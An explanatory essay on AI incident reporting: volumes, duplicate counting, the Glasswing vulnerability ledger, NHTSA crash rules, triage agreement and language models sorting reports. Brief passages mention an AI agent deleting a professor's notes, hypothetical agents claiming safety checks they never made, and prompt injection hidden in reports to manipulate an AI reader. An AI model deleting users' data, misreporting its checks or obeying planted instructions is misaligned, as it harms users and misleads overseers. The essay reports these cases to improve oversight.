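The OECD calls its tool an "automated media discourse monitor", and the entries fit that description. On 10 November 2026 the software labelled Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs as an incident, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts as a hazard. No AI system had malfunctioned in either case. A day earlier the software had listed a case much closer to what a safety analyst would want, which counts as one entry, the same as each of the others. Anthropic's Claude had deleted a year of a law professor's lecture notes during a routine edit, though the professor got them back.

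Human editors run the AI Incident Database and are more selective. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell them to leave out ordinary service outages, failures that stay inside testing, and general criticism of a product. But what the editors find still depends on what somebody has published and where they look. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed fake videos around its election and then searched the local press for earlier cases. The roundup of these incidents warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

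Booth (2026) reports in TIME that the database's count rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. As with aviation reports, a higher count does not necessarily mean more danger, because more people were using AI and more journalists were writing about it.

Companies could supply better data, but mostly don't. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, attributes this to fear of lawsuits, but adds that many companies collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve part of the same purpose as incident reports but aren't labeled that way. Companies therefore already hold a large supply of reports.

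### What could multiply the reports

Mengesha and colleagues note that general-purpose AI has reached billions of users. Suppose one reporting body serves a billion of them. Suppose also that each report gets one five-minute reading by one person, and that each reader does this work six hours a day, 21 days a month.

| Users who report in a given month | Reports a month | Readers needed |
|---|---|---|
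| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 66 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 661 |

The second row is roughly the number of reports NASA receives now. Handling the number in the last row would take a large office just for the first reading, even though that row assumes only one user in a thousand complains. Nobody knows which row is realistic, because no comparable body exists for AI.

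Automated monitors could add more reports. Sidhu and colleagues describe screening conversations in two stages, first with quick filters and then with slower, more thorough software. If a product handles a billion conversations a day and the two stages flag only one in a million for human review, people still have 1,000 alerts a day to check. Somebody has to decide which of these should become incident reports, though most need not.

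AI can also write the reports. Filling in a form takes time, which has always limited the number of reports, including bad ones. An agent could write a fluent, detailed report every time a tool returned an error, and send it to every organisation that accepts reports. Mistakes in such reports can cause harm. Atherton's roundup lists a case in which an AI-assisted threat report by Koi Security, a security company, allegedly caused another company's internet domains to be blocked.

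### What happened in software security

Software security has already faced many of the same problems. People who find a flaw report it to the program's maintainers, and many flaws then get an entry in a public catalogue called CVE. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 of the year's entries to Anthropic, roughly 0.5 per cent of the total. This implies between 80,000 and 98,000 entries by early November, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025.

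Anthropic's 442 entries explain little of that rise, but its Project Glasswing is the best example of where work accumulates. Anthropic launched the project in April 2026 and, with its partners, uses its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. It publishes a ledger of the flaws found in open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. The September figures below come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). The November figures come from VulnCheck, where Garrity works, and from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

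| | Early September 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

Most of the 37,966 findings never reached a maintainer because Anthropic had not checked them, so critics' comparison of that total with the 217 fixes is misleading. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 findings by October, and calls human checking the bottleneck. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, also points out that the ledger omits what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

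Maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of the flaws they had been told about, which is a fairer comparison. Some of the rest were probably recent, and the ledger may not show all the fixes, because Anthropic did not update it between May and early September. But finding flaws had become much faster than fixing them, since the number of open reports more than doubled in two months while the number of fixes rose by 15.

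Maintainers had complained about AI-written reports well before this, for a different reason. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was getting long, confidently worded reports of flaws that did not exist. In 2025 he began asking reporters whether they had used AI and banning those who sent him junk. At the end of January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports, which removed the main reason to send a speculative one.

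Anthropic writes that maintainers used to get "mostly slop" from language models and now get high-quality reports. But maintainers still have to spend time reading them, including those that turn out not to describe a security flaw. curl decided that 19 of the 34 published reports it received through Anthropic's new scanning service did not describe a security flaw, and it confirmed six as low-severity flaws, according to 量子位's *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026). Anthropic puts its own rate of correct findings at 94.2 per cent, which may be compatible with curl's figures because a finding can be a genuine bug without being a security risk.

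Anthropic's scanning service is opt-in, so a project that can't keep up with the reports doesn't have to join. AI incident reporting could similarly let each receiver limit how many machine-written reports it accepts in a week. Reports of AI incidents would be harder to check than reports of software flaws, though. A maintainer can often confirm a software flaw by running the code, but a chatbot that gave dangerous advice one day may answer the same question sensibly the next.

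### Four years of mandatory crash reports

One American scheme has already required companies to report large numbers of failures by automated systems. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting. It covered crashes involving self-driving vehicles or cars with driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, if the system had been active within 30 seconds of the crash.

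A company had to report a serious crash within one day of learning of it, and send an update ten days later. A crash counted as serious if somebody died or went to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist was involved, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle needed towing. Companies with self-driving vehicles also had to send a monthly report of all other crashes.

The order brought in many reports of minor damage, such as scraped bumpers. It also produced duplicates, because a vehicle's manufacturer and its operator could both report the same crash, and either could later send a corrected version. NHTSA published each version as a separate row and added a field that marks rows about the same crash. Counting rows without using that field overstates the number of crashes.

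The figures also depended on how companies learned of crashes. NHTSA's first release, in June 2022, covered 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance, and 273 of them involved Teslas. But Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers often found out only when a customer complained. A duty to report can therefore make the company with the best monitoring look the most dangerous. NHTSA warned against using the numbers to rank manufacturers.

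NHTSA loosened the rules in June 2025, saying that it wanted to drop unnecessary and duplicative requirements.

| | 2021 rules | 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a serious crash | 1 day, with an update after 10 | 5 days |
| Driver-assistance crash where the only trigger was a tow | Report | No report |
| Minor crash of a self-driving vehicle | Report monthly | Report monthly if damage probably exceeds $1,000 |

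The longer deadline probably does little harm and may give fuller first reports. The $1,000 threshold excludes scrapes. Dropping crashes that qualified only because a car was towed is harder to defend, because a car that can't drive away has usually hit something with force, and the driver may have escaped injury by luck.

The best-known case under the order involved incomplete reports from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran robotaxis. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but omitted the dragging.

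Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in September 2024. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay another $500,000. These were small sums for a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise lost far more when California suspended its permits for driverless cars three weeks after the crash, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. The developers of most AI models have no permit that a regulator could suspend. Cruise's cameras had also recorded the car dragging the pedestrian, so investigators could check the report against the video. A regulator that receives a short, guarded report about a misbehaving chatbot would need the logs to make the same check.

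### One fault in a thousand products

The Cruise crash was one event that injured one person. But all of Cruise's robotaxis used the same software, and the company recalled 950 of them to correct it. Car regulators keep separate records of events and faults, using crash reports for events and recalls for faults. AI has no equivalent of the recall record, so a count of AI "incidents" can mix events with faults.

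The AI Incident Database groups articles about the same event under one incident. It records a separate event as a "variant" of an existing incident if it involves the same system, a similar cause and a similar harm. The database recorded one incident when Discord, a chat service, reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake over harmless images, but two when two companies' delivery robots each crashed into a Chicago bus shelter within three days. Both decisions follow the rule, but the combined total of three incidents means very little.

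Mengesha and colleagues ran into the same problem when they searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025, which they estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Nearly all of these conversations came from a few entries that summarised many cases, including one based on OpenAI's own figures about its users. The number of entries rose sixfold and the estimated number of conversations rose at least 5,000-fold, but neither increase is a good estimate of how much the danger grew.

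An invented example shows how reports could be merged by cause. A language model answers customers' questions for 1,000 online shops. After an update, it sometimes gives one customer another customer's address. Over the next week, a reporting body receives 900 reports, which its analysts work through in four steps.

1. They group reports that share a shop, a customer and a time. The 900 reports describe 700 separate leaks at 400 shops.
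2. They ask the developer which model version each shop was using, since few customers will know that a model is involved at all.
3. They rerun the 700 requests on the versions from before and after the update. In 690 cases only the new version leaks the address. In six cases, all at one shop, both versions do, and it turns out that the shop's own database has mixed up its records. The last four leaks never recur.
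4. They link the 690 leaks to one fault and the six to another, and leave the remaining four unexplained.

| What they count | Number | What the number is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 900 | Planning staff |
| Leaks | 700 | Judging how often the model failed |
| Shops | 400 | Deciding whom to warn |
| Customers exposed, from the shops' logs | 2,600 | Compensation |
| Faults | 2, and 4 leaks unexplained | Deciding what to repair |

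Merging reduces 700 investigations to two, plus a few unresolved cases. Analysts have to merge after the test in the third step, because all 700 leaks look identical in the reports. If they had merged them by description, they would have told the shop with the bad database to wait for a model update that could not help it. They should keep the individual leaks on file after linking them, because a leak that continues after the repair is the best sign that they merged too many.

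The third step will often be harder than this. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that attacks on AI are generally independent of the model, so a trick that works on one developer's system may work on its competitors'. Grouping reports by model would then split one weakness into several records. Agents add another difficulty because they assemble tools, data and other agents as they go, so the conditions that caused a failure may never occur again. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) therefore want reports to include the agent's memory, tool use and messages. They note that EU law requires companies to keep some logs for only six months, which may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent's memory gradually. They also say that how to tell whether an incident on one agent would happen on others is an open question.

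### One form for everybody

Someone who finds a flaw that affects many AI models currently has to report it to each developer separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more. On 1 July 2026 they released their system, FLARE-AI, as a demonstration. It replaces the separate reports with a single form.

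The form has six required fields and up to 30 optional ones. It shows a question only if earlier answers make it relevant, so a user with a simple complaint can finish quickly, while a researcher can add the technical detail developers need. Reporters don't have to know whether they have found a "vulnerability" or an "incident", since their first answers determine which it is. The form then suggests developers, security agencies and databases that should receive the report, and produces a version that software can read. For now it delivers reports to only a few organisations that have agreed to take them. Otherwise the reporter gets a file and a list of places to send it.

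FLARE-AI does well at reducing the effort of reporting, which is one of the most common reasons hospital staff give for staying silent. But it could make the volume problem worse if one report goes to twelve organisations and each reads it from scratch. Because the format is shared, every copy could carry the same identification number, and the first organisation to check a report could then pass its verdict to the other eleven. The organisations would have to trust one another's work, and competing developers may not agree to that.

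### Sorting by severity

The usual way to handle too many reports is to read the most serious first, which requires people to agree on how serious each one is. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested this with two reviewers who had backgrounds in AI research. They separately scored the same 10 incidents from the AI Incident Database for 10 kinds of harm. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, with near misses penalised less than large gaps.

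That is low for a judgement that a whole queue might depend on. Part of the problem was that the reviewers had only the press reports to work from, but somebody triaging a new report will usually know even less. The vehicle order avoided the problem by relying on things that anyone can observe, such as whether an airbag inflated. An AI reporting form could similarly include questions about whether anybody needed medical care, whether the system acted without permission, and whether the problem is still happening. The answers would sort reports less finely than a severity score, but two readers would be more likely to sort them the same way.

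### Tracking trends without a full count

Two 2026 proposals try to draw useful conclusions from incomplete counts. Mengesha and colleagues first have the analyst state who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates the trends in harm and in use separately. If recorded scams using cloned voices doubled in a year while the use of voice cloning tripled, the harm per use would have fallen by a third, and the method would classify the problem as "mitigating" even though the number of victims had doubled. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst must not give an answer.

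Abraham and colleagues borrow from how health agencies track epidemics, sorting each type of incident into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". They tried to assign the phases with statistical models, found the models inadequate on their own, and concluded that a panel of experts should decide with the models' help. To show why wording matters, they cite a blog post on the AI Incident Database which stated that deepfake fraud was now "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline attributing a similar claim to a "study".

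Both methods could help a government decide which problem needs attention. Neither would tell an analyst which of this morning's reports to open.

### Language models as readers

The MIT study mainly tested whether language models could sort incidents. It compared eight models' answers with the verdicts that the two reviewers reached after discussing their disagreements. On severity scores, several models agreed with those verdicts at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, which is a modest standard. The models did worst at assigning each incident to a risk level under the EU AI Act. The reviewers had agreed fairly well on that, at 0.56, but four of the eight models scored below zero, which means they agreed with the reviewers less than random guessing would.

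The researchers then had one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, read the mistaken explanations and suggest clearer instructions. With those instructions, it matched the reviewers' level of agreement on all five classification tasks. But the researchers had written the new instructions to correct mistakes on the same 10 incidents, and they say a larger test should follow. They also tested consistency by giving each model the same incident three times. Opus 4.6 repeated its answers 94 per cent of the time, and Haiku 4.5, the least consistent model, did so 69 per cent of the time.

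Newer models would probably score higher. The more serious limit is that the study did not measure how often a model gives an urgent report low priority, which is the error that matters most in triage. Ten incidents would be too few to establish that rate anyway. A model that caught all of 10 urgent reports could still miss up to about a quarter of them in the long run, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that it misses fewer than 1 in 100, it would have to catch about 300 in a row. Nobody has published such a test for AI incident reports, and collecting 300 urgent ones would take substantial work.

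A model that reads reports can also be attacked through them. Pustozerova and colleagues' experts worried about attacks on the reporting system, and Atherton's roundup includes a petition to a Brazilian labour court that reportedly contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate an AI system called Galileu. A company or its critic could hide an instruction in a report to rate it as urgent or trivial. The model should therefore treat reports as material to classify, not as instructions, though current models don't do this perfectly. It also should not be able to delete anything.

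### The badly written report

Suppose a warehouse worker writes, in a second language, "the helper say door is lock but door is open". The report names no product and no injury. Software would probably rank it below a polished two-page account of a chatbot's rude reply, especially now that anyone can use AI to polish a report. But the worker's report may be the first sign that an agent is claiming to have made safety checks it never made.

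Software that learns from past incidents will tend to do worst on reports of new kinds of danger, because they don't resemble the incidents it learned from. Suppose 100,000 reports arrive in a month and 10 of them describe a new kind of danger. The software passes 10,000 reports to human analysts, including five of those 10. The other five are among the 90,000 it rejects. If the analysts check a random 1 per cent of the rejects, or 900 reports, they have only about a 5 per cent chance of finding any of the five.

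Improving the report before it is ranked would help more. A language model could reply in the worker's own language and ask which door it was, what the "helper" is and how the worker found out. Three short answers might show that an unreadable report describes something alarming. This would require few resources, but it only works if the reporter left a way to reply.

The reporting body can also keep the reports it rejects. Two years after the AI Incident Database opened, its editors had a backlog of submissions that did not qualify as incidents because no harm had happened yet. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a separate category for these, called "issues", on the grounds that they still showed where harm might occur. If the warehouse worker's report stays in a searchable file of this kind, software can match it with a report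 six months later from a nurse in another country, who writes that an agent said it had checked a drug cabinet when it had not.
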